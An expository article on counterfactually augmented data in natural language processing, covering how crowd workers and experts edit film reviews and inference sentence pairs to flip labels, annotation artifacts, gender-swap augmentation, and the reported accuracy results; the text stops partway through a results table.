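# Counterfactually augmented data in natural language processing and how it is made

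## What counterfactually augmented data is and the problem it addresses

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is a dataset that pairs original texts with versions edited just enough to make a different label correct. For example, a negative film review mentions "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and awards 3 stars out of 10. Changing "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8 makes the review positive while leaving nearly all of its wording intact. The text before editing is the original example, the edited text is the revised example, and together they form a counterfactual pair. Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, train programs on such pairs to respond to what makes a review negative and ignore words that are merely common in negative reviews. They also use the pairs to test whether a program does this. The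 sports-movie edit comes from *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, who hired crowd workers to write the collection that gave the method its name.

### What classifiers learn from their training data

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list. In sentiment analysis, the text might be a film review and the labels "positive" and "negative". In natural language inference (NLI), the input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the label is "entailment" if the premise entails the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it contradicts it, and "neutral" if it does neither. If the premise is that students are inside a lecture hall, "Students are indoors" is an entailment and "Students are on the soccer field" is a contradiction. The gold label is the one that is correct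 by human judgment, and the prediction is the one the classifier outputs.

A modern classifier learns its decision rules through training instead of having them written by hand. During training, the program predicts labels for many examples whose correct labels, called gold labels, are known, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the program's internal numbers, or weights, to reduce the errors. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model, such as Google's BERT, that has already been trained on a large amount of general text, and so needs fewer labeled examples. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set, usually a portion of the same collection that they kept out of training.

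This procedure does not distinguish words that express an opinion from words that happen to accompany one. If reviewers in the collection mostly disliked horror films, "horror" is good evidence of a negative label, and training will give it weight. Kaushik and colleagues found this in simple linear classifiers trained on IMDb film reviews, where "horror", "script" and "minutes" counted toward a negative prediction and "romantic" and "lives" toward a positive one. Such a word is a spurious feature, one that goes with a label in a particular dataset without determining it. "Terrible" is a robust feature, because its relation to the label holds across datasets.

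Correlation alone does not distinguish features that determine a label from features that merely occur with it, so Kaushik and colleagues borrow a test from causal reasoning. They ask whether the label would still apply if the feature changed and everything else stayed the same. A negative review of a horror film would still be negative if the film were a romance. An ordinary test set is unlikely to reveal that a model relies on genre, since it contains the same pattern as the training data. The mistake is more likely to show in an out-of-domain test, such as when a model trained on film reviews classifies product reviews.

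One of the best-documented cases is SNLI, the Stanford NLI dataset, which has about 550,000 sentence pairs. Its creators showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write three hypotheses, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) inferred from these hypotheses the shortcuts that workers seem to have used. For a contradiction, workers negated something or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts nearly any activity. For an entailment, they made the caption vaguer, changing a dog to an "animal" and a beach to "outdoors". The paper calls such regularities annotation artifacts. The instructions may be partly responsible, because their sample entailment for a caption about two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors."

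These cues help classifiers a lot. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural classifier that saw only the hypotheses. It labeled 69.00% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.28% for always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues got 67.0% with a much simpler model that looks only at single words and adjacent word pairs. Hypothesis-only classifiers did better than guessing the most common label on six of the ten NLI datasets that Poliak and colleagues tried, with the widest gap on SNLI. Models that do see the premise seem to rely on the same cues. DIIN, a strong NLI system of the time, scored 93.4% on the SNLI test pairs that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only model got right and 72.7% on the ones it got wrong.

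A low hypothesis-only score does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts, though. To demonstrate this, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, copied every SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced each premise with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance on this data, but a classifier that sees the premise can label every example correctly without doing any inference.

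Deleting the offending examples does not easily solve the problem either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mostly in entailments and neutral pairs, which makes it a new artifact. They suggested balancing artifacts across the labels instead, and counterfactual pairs are one way to do that.

### How the pairs cancel a spurious feature

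In an invented example, 100 reviews contain the word "horror", of which 80 are negative and 20 are positive. Editors write a revised copy of each review with the opposite label, leaving "horror" in place because changing the genre would not reverse the label. This adds 80 positive copies of the negative reviews and 20 negative copies of the positive ones. The combined set has 100 negative and 100 positive reviews containing "horror", so the word alone no longer predicts the label.

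The effect on "terrible" is different. If 90 of 100 reviews containing the word are negative, editors who make those 90 positive will generally remove it, so the edited copies add nothing to its positive count. When editors make the other 10 reviews negative, they may well keep the word, for example where it describes a film's villain. "Terrible" would then appear in 100 negative reviews and 10 positive ones, which ties it more closely to the negative label than before. This process doesn't require a list of spurious words in advance, but the result depends on which words the editors change.

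In NLI, the same reasoning applies to whole sentences. The hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd" follows from a premise about an elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair. Changing "woman" to "person" in the premise makes the gold label neutral. The same hypothesis now appears with two labels, so a classifier that sees only hypotheses can't learn a consistent label for it.

### Gold labels and predictions

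Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, state the task of making a revised example as a constrained optimization problem:

$$\min_{c}\ \mathrm{dist}(x, c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(c) = y'$$

Here $x$ is the original text with label $y$, $c$ is the revised text, $\mathrm{dist}$ measures how much the two differ, and $y'$ is the intended label, which is not $y$. In the survey, $f$ is a trained classifier, so the constraint applies to its prediction. That suits one common use of counterfactuals, explaining a classifier's decisions. For CAD, $f$ has to stand for human judgment, so the gold label of $c$ must be $y'$.

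The literature uses "label flip" for both a change in the gold label and a change in a classifier's output, which makes the two easy to confuse. It is safer to keep the term for the first and call the second a prediction flip. Either can happen without the other. Replacing "horror" with "romantic" in a mildly unfavorable review may switch the prediction of a classifier that relies on genre to "positive", though any reader would still call the review negative. Adding that text to the training data as a positive example would reinforce the error that CAD is meant to remove. Conversely, an editor may make a horror review favorable while the same classifier continues to label it negative. The edit fails if judged by the classifier's output, but it is among the most useful kinds of training example.

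Other kinds of edited text resemble counterfactual revisions on the page and differ in what happens to the label.

| Kind of edit | Gold label | Prediction of a sound classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual revision | changes | changes |
| Adversarial example | stays the same | stays the same, though the attacker wants it to change |
| Paraphrase | stays the same | stays the same |
| Gender-swapped text | stays the same (in tasks where gender is irrelevant) | stays the same |

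In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) present contrast sets, which are small groups of test examples made by editing one original, usually so that the gold label changes. They call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of these sets. An attacker looks for an edit that fools the classifier without changing the correct answer. Style transfer, which rewrites a text in another style, is more similar to contrast sets, but it may replace the whole sentence. Wang and colleagues count it as the same task only when the edits must also be minimal.

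### Gender-swapped text

Gender swapping is the method most likely to be confused with counterfactually augmented data, because its inventors called it counterfactual data augmentation. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) took sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late" and added copies with "she". One task was coreference resolution, which is working out which expressions refer to the same person. "The doctor" and the pronoun should be linked in both versions, so each training example $(x, y)$ is paired with $(c(x), y)$, where $c(x)$ is the swapped text and $y$ is unchanged. For one coreference system, the paper's measure of occupational gender bias fell from 3.00 to 1.03, while the system's score on the original test set went from 67.2 to 67.4.

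A gender swap changes the spurious feature and keeps the label, while a counterfactual revision does the opposite. The swap is easy to automate with a word list, but someone has to know beforehand which feature is spurious.

Lu and colleagues left gendered words unchanged when the words referred to a named person, to avoid turning "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth". In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) noticed that this can strengthen a stereotype, because a passage about Tom in which "he" is a powerful executive appears twice in the enlarged corpus. They swapped first names as well, pairing 2,500 male names with 2,500 female names by how common each is and how strongly it is associated with one gender. They also proposed swapping each document in place with probability one half, which avoids duplicating the corpus.

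In Spanish, changing a male engineer to a female one also changes the article and adjective, from "el ingeniero experto" to "la ingeniera experta". *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for making such changes. It parses each sentence, changes the gender of one noun, uses a probabilistic model of grammatical agreement to infer which other words must change, and generates the new forms. About 90% of the word forms were correct in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. When two nouns described the same person, as in "engineer and writer", the method sometimes made only one of them feminine. It still reduced gender stereotyping in language models by a factor of 2.5 on average across four languages.

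### Forerunners

The idea of learning from a small difference is much older than counterfactually augmented data. Linguists use minimal pairs, words such as "pat" and "bat" that differ in one sound and in meaning, to show that the two sounds are distinct in a language. Winograd schemas, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed as a test of machine intelligence, apply a similar idea to sentences. In the best-known one, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because they "feared" or "advocated" violence, and the choice of verb determines whether "they" refers to the councilmen or the demonstrators.

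Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, came closest to CAD, and with film reviews. An annotator highlighted the phrases that justified each review's label, about eight or nine per review, and a program made contrast documents by deleting one highlighted phrase at a time. Training then required the classifier to be surer of the original than of the contrast document. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, an original $x$ with label $y$ (+1 or −1) and a contrast document $v$, the condition is

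$$y\,(w \cdot x - w \cdot v) \geq \mu$$

where $\mu$ sets the size of the gap and the training procedure tolerates some violations at a cost. At the largest training size accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The highlighting roughly doubled the time most annotators spent on a review.

A contrast document, however, carries weaker evidence for the same label. A strongly negative review with one complaint removed is usually still negative, so it cannot serve as an ordinary training example of the positive class. In CAD, the editor also adds evidence for the opposite label.

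### What makes a good edit

Researchers mostly judge edits by four measures. Validity is the share of edits that reach the intended label. A group of people, a trained classifier or a vote among several models may judge this, and scores from different judges are not interchangeable (researchers later disagreed about who or what should judge). Closeness is how little the edit changes the text, measured by edit distance (the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced) or by a model's estimate of similarity in meaning. Fluency is whether the result reads like something a person would write. It can be scored by human raters or by a language model's perplexity, which is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. Diversity is how much several revisions of the same text differ from one another.

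It is hard to do well on all of them at once. In "The film is a terrible waste of two good actors," swapping "terrible" for "great" changes one word and reads well, but the sentence is still negative, so the edit is invalid. "The film is a wonderful showcase for two good actors" is valid but changes three words. Inserting "not" before "a terrible waste" adds only one word, but readers may disagree about whether such faint praise makes the sentence positive. A method that inserts "not" everywhere will also produce almost no diversity, even though it scores well on closeness. Wang and colleagues observe that prioritizing closeness typically lowers validity. They also warn that many methods discard their bad outputs before scoring, which makes them look better than methods that keep everything.

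The same survey sorts 66 studies into four families by how they produce the text. In manual generation, people do the editing, which gives high quality at a high price. Joint learning turns the constrained problem above into a single quantity to minimize,

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, c) + \lambda\, \ell(f(c), y')$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the classifier's output is from the intended label. The trade-off is explicit here: a larger $\lambda$ buys validity with closeness. Such methods give little control over which words change. Identify-then-generate methods first pick out the words that matter and then replace them, which allows precise edits at the cost of a more complicated procedure. The newest family prompts a large language model for the revision. That needs no training and costs less than human editors, but the results depend heavily on the prompt. Because the survey groups methods by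 mechanism and not by purpose, tools built to explain a classifier, for which a prediction flip is enough, stand beside tools built to make training data, for which it is not.

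## Crowd workers rewrite reviews and sentence pairs, 2019

Kaushik and colleagues posted their study in September 2019 and presented it at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2020. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for a fee, to edit texts from two standard datasets, IMDb film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs. The workers received a label and had to change the text until the label fit, whereas crowd workers usually read a text and supply its label.

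*SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reprints a short pair from the collection. The original reviewer calls a film "Long, boring, blasphemous" and was "so glad" to see the credits. In the revised review, the film is "Long, fascinating, soulful" and the reviewer is "so sad" when the credits roll. The editor kept "Long", which now describes a good film, and used "sad" in a positive review.

### How the editors worked

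Kaushik and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States who had completed at least 500 tasks and had an approval rate above 97%. They ran pilot rounds to set the pay and improve the instructions. In all, 713 people contributed, and the final datasets contain edits by 518 of them.

The researchers dropped the longest 20% of IMDb reviews to keep editing manageable, then drew 2,500 from the training portion, half of them positive. Each worker saw a review, its new label and a text box. The researchers asked workers to make a small number of changes that left the text coherent and made the new label accurate, and not to change anything unnecessarily. That last request was essential because a worker could write a coherent, accurately labeled review from scratch, but this would remove the original's spurious features, which cancel out only if they appear under both labels.

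Two workers edited each review. Over four weeks the researchers read all the revisions and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment had not changed. Neither revision was acceptable for 60 reviews. For each of the remaining 2,440, the researchers chose one acceptable revision at random, which gave 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation (choosing settings during development) and 488 for testing. No second group of people labeled the results, so the validity of the revised reviews depends on the researchers' own reading, which was meant to catch edits that were "outright wrong".

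The researchers started with 2,500 SNLI pairs, balanced across the three labels, and set up two tasks. Workers rewrote only the hypothesis in one task and only the premise in the other. Each task asked for one edit toward each of the two labels that the pair did not have, so every original had four revisions. The instructions avoided technical terms and described the second sentence as definitely true, definitely false or possibly true if the first was true. The researchers checked the sentence pairs more strictly than the reviews.

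Three other workers then judged whether each revised pair had its intended label. The researchers accepted unanimous verdicts and settled split votes themselves. They kept an original only if all four of its edits, two kinds for each of two labels, were valid, and so discarded about 9% of the data. The failure rate of single edits may have been much lower, since one bad edit was enough to remove all four. If every discarded original had exactly one bad edit, 2.3% of the edits failed, which is close to the share of rejected reviews.

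The final NLI training set has 1,666 originals and 6,664 revisions, half with a new premise and half with a new hypothesis. Another 800 revisions are for validation and 1,600 for testing. Researchers still use the collection. In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained four language models on it. They count 4,880 reviews and 11,330 sentence pairs, including the originals.

### Time and pay

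In the pilot rounds, workers spent roughly five minutes on a review and four on a sentence. Each revision paid $0.65, or $7.80 an hour for reviews and $9.75 for sentences. The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 since July 2009, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Minimum Wage* page. Kaushik and colleagues timed the tasks to make sure everyone earned more than that, but a worker who took six minutes on a review would have earned $6.50 an hour.

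Workers earned $0.15 for each sentence pair they verified. The study cost $10,778.14 in total, or about $0.94 for each of the 11,504 revisions in the final datasets, including verification and discarded edits. At the speeds seen in the pilot, the editing alone would have taken close to 1,100 hours.

The published rates do not quite match the reported total. About 15,000 revisions at $0.65 each, plus three $0.15 checks on each of 10,000 revised sentence pairs, would cost $14,250, so some payments must have covered several pairs at once. If one $0.15 payment covered all four revisions of an original, the total would be $10,875, which is close to the reported figure.

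### What the editors changed

Kaushik and colleagues sorted the review edits into eight common kinds. One is changing a numerical rating, as in the sports-movie review. Across the other seven, editors did much more than swap adjectives.

| Kind of edit | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a modifier | "thoroughly captivating" | "thoroughly mind numbing" |
| Inserting a modifier | "landscape and setting" | "predictable landscape and setting" |
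| Inserting a phrase | "hardly any action" | "hardly any action (or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)" |
| Weakening with a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Recasting a fact as a hope | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Suggesting sarcasm | "deep and realistic view" | "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks, followed by "who are they kidding?" |
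| Shifting the perspective | "not all of the story makes full sense" | "some of the story makes sense" |

A program with a list of antonyms could replace "captivating", but it could not produce "supposed to be fantastic", where the favorable word remains and the surrounding words cancel the praise.

In NLI, the edits concern facts more than opinions. Some examples follow, with the unedited sentence of each pair shortened.

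| Edited sentence | Edit | Unedited sentence | Change of gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | removes "while camping" | a woman washes dishes on a riverbank | neutral to entailment |
| Hypothesis | "no glasses" becomes "bifocals" | an older man with glasses looks surprised | contradiction to neutral |
| Hypothesis | "another woman" becomes "a family member" | a blond woman speaks to a brunette woman | entailment to neutral |
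| Hypothesis | "three children" becomes "many children" | a lady has a baby and four other children with her | contradiction to entailment |
| Premise | adds "away from his friend" | the man was walking to meet a friend | neutral to contradiction |
| Premise | adds "with only a camera" to a man on a riverbank | he is fishing | neutral to contradiction |
| Premise | removes "left pocket" from a girl with a tennis ball | the girl has a tennis ball in her pocket | entailment to neutral |
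| Premise | "cutting something with scissors" becomes "reading something about scissors" | a woman uses a tool | entailment to contradiction |

"Neutral" seems at least as good a label for the last pair as "contradiction", because a woman reading about scissors might also be using a tool.

Because two people edited each review, Kaushik and colleagues could measure how far they agreed on where to edit. They marked the positions that each editor had replaced or added to, and computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of positions $A$ and $B$:

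$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Agreement between two editors is the number of positions both changed, divided by the number that at least one of them changed. It averaged 25.5%, which would mean about four positions in common for two editors who each changed ten. Agreement was 41.6% on reviews of up to 50 tokens (roughly, words) and fell to 16.2% on the longest ones.

There are many ways to reverse a review, and the dataset contains one for each original. Kaushik and colleagues hoped that comparing the two versions would reveal which parts of a text determine its label. The low agreement between editors limits what these comparisons can show, since one editor may have left alone a phrase that another thought essential.

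When editors made a review positive, "bad", "worst" and "waste" were among the words they most often removed, and "great", "best" and "amazing" were among those they most often added. When workers turned an NLI hypothesis into a contradiction, "no" was among the ten words they inserted most often, but it was not in the top ten for either of the other labels. Gururangan and colleagues had found the same habit in the workers who wrote SNLI. Rewriting hypotheses can evidently bring back the artifacts that the editing was supposed to cancel.

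### Results on film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier. Naive Bayes and the support vector machine (SVM) are linear models that weigh individual words and ignore their order. The Bi-LSTM, a neural network that processes text in both directions, was trained only on the reviews. The ELMo classifier is a similar network that starts from word representations learned on general text. BERT was the strongest of the five, though it is small and weak by current standards.

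The table gives accuracy in percent, first on the 488 original test reviews and then on their 488 revised counterparts. Random guessing would score about 50% on either set.

| Training data | Naive Bayes | SVM | Bi-LSTM | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 74.9 / 47.3 | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 81.9 / 66.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 50.9 / 88.7 | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 63.8 / 82.0 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
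| Both (3,400) | 86.1 / 91.2 | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 85.0 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 82.4 / 48.2 | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 82.4 / 61.1 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 84.3 / 42.8 | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 86.5 / 64.3 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revised | 85.2 / 48.4 | 87.8 / 76.2 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 88.3 / 84.6 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

The linear models trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on revised ones, and models trained on revised reviews did badly on originals. BERT lost much less, 5.2 points in one direction and 10.4 in the other. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that its pretraining on a larger body of text helped, because the spurious patterns in film reviews may not have held there.

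Every model trained on both the original and revised reviews scored above 80% on both test sets. Because the combined training set is twice the size of either half, the fair comparison is with models trained on 3,400 original reviews. Compared with those, the SVM and BERT scored 1.4 and 1.7 points lower on the original test reviews, while the other three models scored higher. On the revised test reviews, BERT gained 9 points and the other four gained at least 30.

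Even with 19,000 unedited reviews for training, BERT scored lower on revised reviews than it did with 3,400 texts in pairs. Naive Bayes trained on the 19,000 fell below chance on revised reviews, as one would expect if it had learned the spurious patterns more thoroughly. Adding the 1,700 revised reviews to the 19,000 originals lowered no model's accuracy on the original test and raised the accuracy of all five on the revised one, though Naive Bayes reached only 48.4% there. Most of the 19,000 reviews have no revised partner, so the genre pattern in them probably outweighs the pairs in a model that does little more than count words.

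The revised reviews also seem easier to classify than ordinary ones. An SVM trained and tested on revised reviews reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for one trained and tested on the originals. This is likely in part because workers with only a few minutes to reverse a review use plain words such as "great" and "bad". A high score on revised reviews is therefore weaker evidence of general skill than it seems.

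The words "horror" and "romantic" had high weights in an SVM trained only on original reviews or only on revised ones, but they stopped predicting sentiment when the two sets were combined. Kaushik and colleagues attribute this to editors never changing such words. That explanation fits "horror" and "romantic" much better than it fits every word on their list, since at least one, "even", is among the ten words that editors most often removed when making a review positive.

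For the second check, they took the original training reviews and deleted the passages that editors had changed, leaving text that would suit either label. Naive Bayes, the SVM and the Bi-LSTM, trained on the remaining text, still labeled between 57.8% and 60.2% of intact test reviews correctly. ELMo and BERT performed at chance. The unedited text therefore carries some signal about the label, although part of that signal may come from real opinions that an editor saw no need to change.

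### Reviews from other sources

If training on pairs makes a model rely less on the quirks of film reviews, the model should do better on other kinds of text. Kaushik and colleagues tested this on Amazon product reviews in six categories, from beauty products to software, as well as on Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on 3,400 originals, then of models trained on 3,400 texts in pairs.

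| Test data | Naive Bayes | SVM | Bi-LSTM | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 66.9 → 82.6 | 74.7 → 77.1 | 65.9 → 82.7 | 79.1 → 78.4 | 80.0 → 85.1 |
| Twitter | 64.6 → 73.9 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 79.3 → 82.9 |
| Yelp | 77.5 → 89.6 | 81.8 → 87.6 | 78.0 → 86.2 | 82.0 → 87.2 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

The pairs helped in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was ELMo on Amazon reviews, which lost 0.7 points. ELMo's gain on Twitter was too small to mean much, while BERT improved by 3.6 to 5.1 points. These results are the study's best evidence that models learn more from CAD than how to handle edited film reviews. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) later gave a causal account of why they might.

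The comparison holds the number of training texts fixed, which favors the revised reviews because each revision cost money, while the 19,000 original reviews already existed with their labels. Kaushik and colleagues did not report how models trained on all 19,000 perform on Amazon, Twitter or Yelp, so their results don't show whether someone with plenty of labeled reviews should pay for edits.

### Results on sentence pairs

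For NLI, they fine-tuned BERT on several data mixtures and tested it on original SNLI pairs, pairs with a revised premise, and pairs with a revised hypothesis.

| Training data | Original pairs | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 with revised premise | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 with revised hypothesis | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
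| 6,600 revised, both kinds | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| 8,300, originals and all revisions | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

BERT was far less robust on sentence pairs than on reviews. When trained on 1,670 original pairs, its accuracy fell by more than 32 points on pairs in which only the premise had been revised. When trained on half a million original pairs, it labeled just over half of the revised-premise pairs correctly. Training it instead on 8,300 examples that included revised pairs raised that accuracy by 10 points.

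Revising premises and revising hypotheses had quite different effects. A model trained on the full mixture scored 20 points higher on revised premises than one trained on the same number of original pairs, but only 3.5 points higher on revised hypotheses, and 4.3 points lower on ordinary SNLI pairs. The model trained on 500,000 original pairs did best on revised hypotheses. Training only on revised hypotheses barely changed accuracy on original pairs, at 71.9%, while training only on revised premises cut it to 50.6%. Revised hypotheses are evidently much like ordinary SNLI hypotheses, and may share their artifacts.

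The hypothesis-only test makes the difference clearer. A Bi-LSTM that had seen 500,000 SNLI hypotheses, and no premises, got 69.0% on original pairs, 53.2% on revised hypotheses and just 15.4% on revised premises. The last figure is less than half of what always guessing the most common label would achieve, and simple arithmetic explains it. When an editor changes only the premise, the hypothesis stays the same and the label becomes one of the two it did not have before. A model that sees only the hypothesis gives the same answer as before. If that answer was right for the original, it is wrong for both revisions. If it was wrong for the original, it is right for exactly one of the two. A model with accuracy $a$ on the originals should therefore score

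$$\frac{1 - a}{2}$$

on the revised premises. With $a = 0.69$ this gives 15.5%, almost exactly what the Bi-LSTM scored.

Training on the full mixture of original and revised pairs removed most of the shortcut. The Bi-LSTM labeled 60.2% of original pairs correctly after training on 8,300 original hypotheses, but only 44.0% after training on the same number of examples from the mixture. Always guessing the most common label would give 34.7%, and training only on revisions did no better, at 32.4%. The way the data is built can explain the mixture's remaining advantage. For each original, three of the five training examples share one hypothesis under three different labels, so a model that sees only the hypothesis can learn nothing from them. The other two have rewritten hypotheses, each with a single label, and there a word such as "no" still helps predict the label.

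Kaushik and colleagues did not test their NLI models on other datasets. Huang, Liu and Bowman did so soon afterward and found that models trained on the augmented data generalized no better than models trained on unaugmented data (*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, 2020).

### Whether models learn to recognize edited text

A classifier might score well on both original and revised texts by detecting which reviews a person has edited and reversing a spurious rule for them. For example, it could count "horror" as negative in ordinary reviews and positive in edited ones. It would then have learned nothing about sentiment that holds beyond these test sets.

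Kaushik and colleagues tested whether editing leaves traces by training models to tell originals from revisions. On reviews, where guessing gives 50%, BERT was right 77.3% of the time, Naive Bayes 69.2% and the SVM 67.4%, so editing clearly leaves traces there. Sentence pairs have two revisions for every original, so always answering "revised" gives 66.7%. BERT did about the same, with 64.8% for revised premises and 69.7% for revised hypotheses.

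For film reviews, BERT could in principle apply one rule to edited text and another to unedited text. BERT can recognize edits, but that does not show that it does so when classifying sentiment, and two other results suggest that this would explain at most part of BERT's improvement. Linear models improved more than BERT did, and they can't switch rules in this way because they give each word one fixed weight whatever the rest of the review contains. BERT also did better on the Amazon, Twitter and Yelp texts, which are unedited. A classifier that changed its behavior only on edited text would not have improved on them.

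### The same data with later models

Newer models have largely closed the gap that Kaushik and colleagues found between accuracy on original and revised film reviews. Bae and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a bigger successor to BERT, on the 1,707 original reviews, and it scored 94.1% on original test reviews and 92.3% on revised ones. Adding the human revisions to the training data raised accuracy on revised reviews to 95.5% and lowered accuracy on originals by a point. The gains on outside data were less consistent than in 2019. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points on tweets and 9.2 on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, but fell by 2.7 points on Yelp and 1.0 on food reviews.

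Sentence pairs remained harder than reviews. After training on original pairs, RoBERTa-large scored 87.5% on original pairs and 69.9% on revised ones. Training with the human revisions raised its score on revised pairs only to 71.6%.

Large language models can attempt the task without training on the pairs, apart from any they saw in online text. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested OpenAI's models of the time. GPT-3.5 labeled 74% of the revised-premise data correctly and GPT-4 labeled 90%, and each model scored nearly the same on revised hypotheses as on revised premises. Giving GPT-3.5 the counterfactual partner of each test pair as a worked example raised its score on revised premises to 90%, while GPT-4's score barely changed, at 89%.

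## Expert-written test sets and the value of an edit, 2020

Kaushik and colleagues used their crowd-written edits for both training and testing. In 2020, other researchers studied these uses separately. Gardner and 25 colleagues edited the test sets of ten datasets by hand. Others asked whether money spent on edited training examples would be better spent on new ones.

### How researchers wrote the contrast sets

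An ordinary test set has the same gaps as the training data, such as the near absence of the word "cat" from SNLI's entailments, and nobody can fill them all. Gardner and colleagues proposed to fill in the surroundings of individual test examples instead, by writing a few close variants of each, mostly with a different gold label. They describe the correct labeling near an example $x$ as the set

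$$\{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

which contains every text $x'$ within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, together with its correct label $y'$. A contrast set is a sample from it. They give no formula for the distance $d$ and leave it to experts to judge which changes are small.

The experts were researchers who knew each dataset well, usually its creators. Gardner and colleagues preferred them to crowd workers because it is hard to explain to an outsider what a dataset is meant to test. They recommend first listing the abilities the dataset is meant to test, then drawing examples from the test set and aiming each edit at one of those abilities. For DROP, whose questions require arithmetic, counting and sorting over a Wikipedia paragraph, the editors added a step of reasoning, reversed a word such as "shortest", or changed the order of events. They changed the order of events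 because crowd workers' questions about which event came first usually followed the order of the paragraph.

| Dataset | Task | Edit | Change in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true | "chow dogs" becomes "cats" | true to false |
| MATRES | put two events in order | "once she was picked" becomes "before she was picked" | "picked" comes after "followed" instead of before it |
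| PERSPECTRUM | decide whether an argument supports a claim | a claim that schools should have uniforms becomes one that they should ban them | against to for |
| BoolQ | answer a yes/no question about a paragraph | "the president" becomes "George Washington" in a question about living in the White House | yes to no |
| UD English | find the grammatical structure of a sentence | "demanded talks with local US commanders" becomes "demanded talks with great urgency" | "with" belongs to "demanded" instead of "talks" |

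Some dataset builders at the time kept only the examples that an existing model got wrong. Gardner and colleagues decided against having a model in the loop because the test set would then reflect that model's weaknesses more than the demands of the task. They accepted trying a model on a handful of edits at the start to decide which abilities to focus on, but not checking its output while editing.

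Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples would take about 17 to 50 hours. Times for individual datasets varied more widely. The 947 DROP edits took about 16 hours, or a minute each. The 588 film review edits, which started from the same originals the crowd workers used in 2019, took about 70 hours, or seven minutes each with checking. Parsing was the slowest, at 10 to 15 minutes per sentence, because few sentences allow the phrase to attach to a different word, and after finding a natural replacement the annotator had to redo part of the grammatical analysis.

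### Scoring a whole set at once

A classifier that gives the same answer to a review and to its reversed copy is right exactly once, and so earns 50% without having noticed the edit. To remove this credit, Gardner and colleagues report consistency:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{sets in which the model gets every example right}}{\text{all sets}}$$

Each set includes the original example. For datasets whose answers are phrases from the text, an answer counts as right if it overlaps closely enough with the correct one.

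For each dataset, the researchers tested a model that was at or near the best of its time and had been trained on the ordinary training data. Most scores in the table are percentages of correct answers. DROP and Quoref use F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and the parsing score covers only the attachments that the edits target. The last column gives human scores on the original and edited examples, where the researchers measured them.

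| Dataset | Edited examples / sets | Model on originals | Model on edited examples | Consistency | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 488 / 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 → 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 217 / 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 → 90.3 |
| BoolQ | 339 / 70 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | |
| DROP | 947 / 623 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | |
| NLVR2 | 994 / 479 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | |
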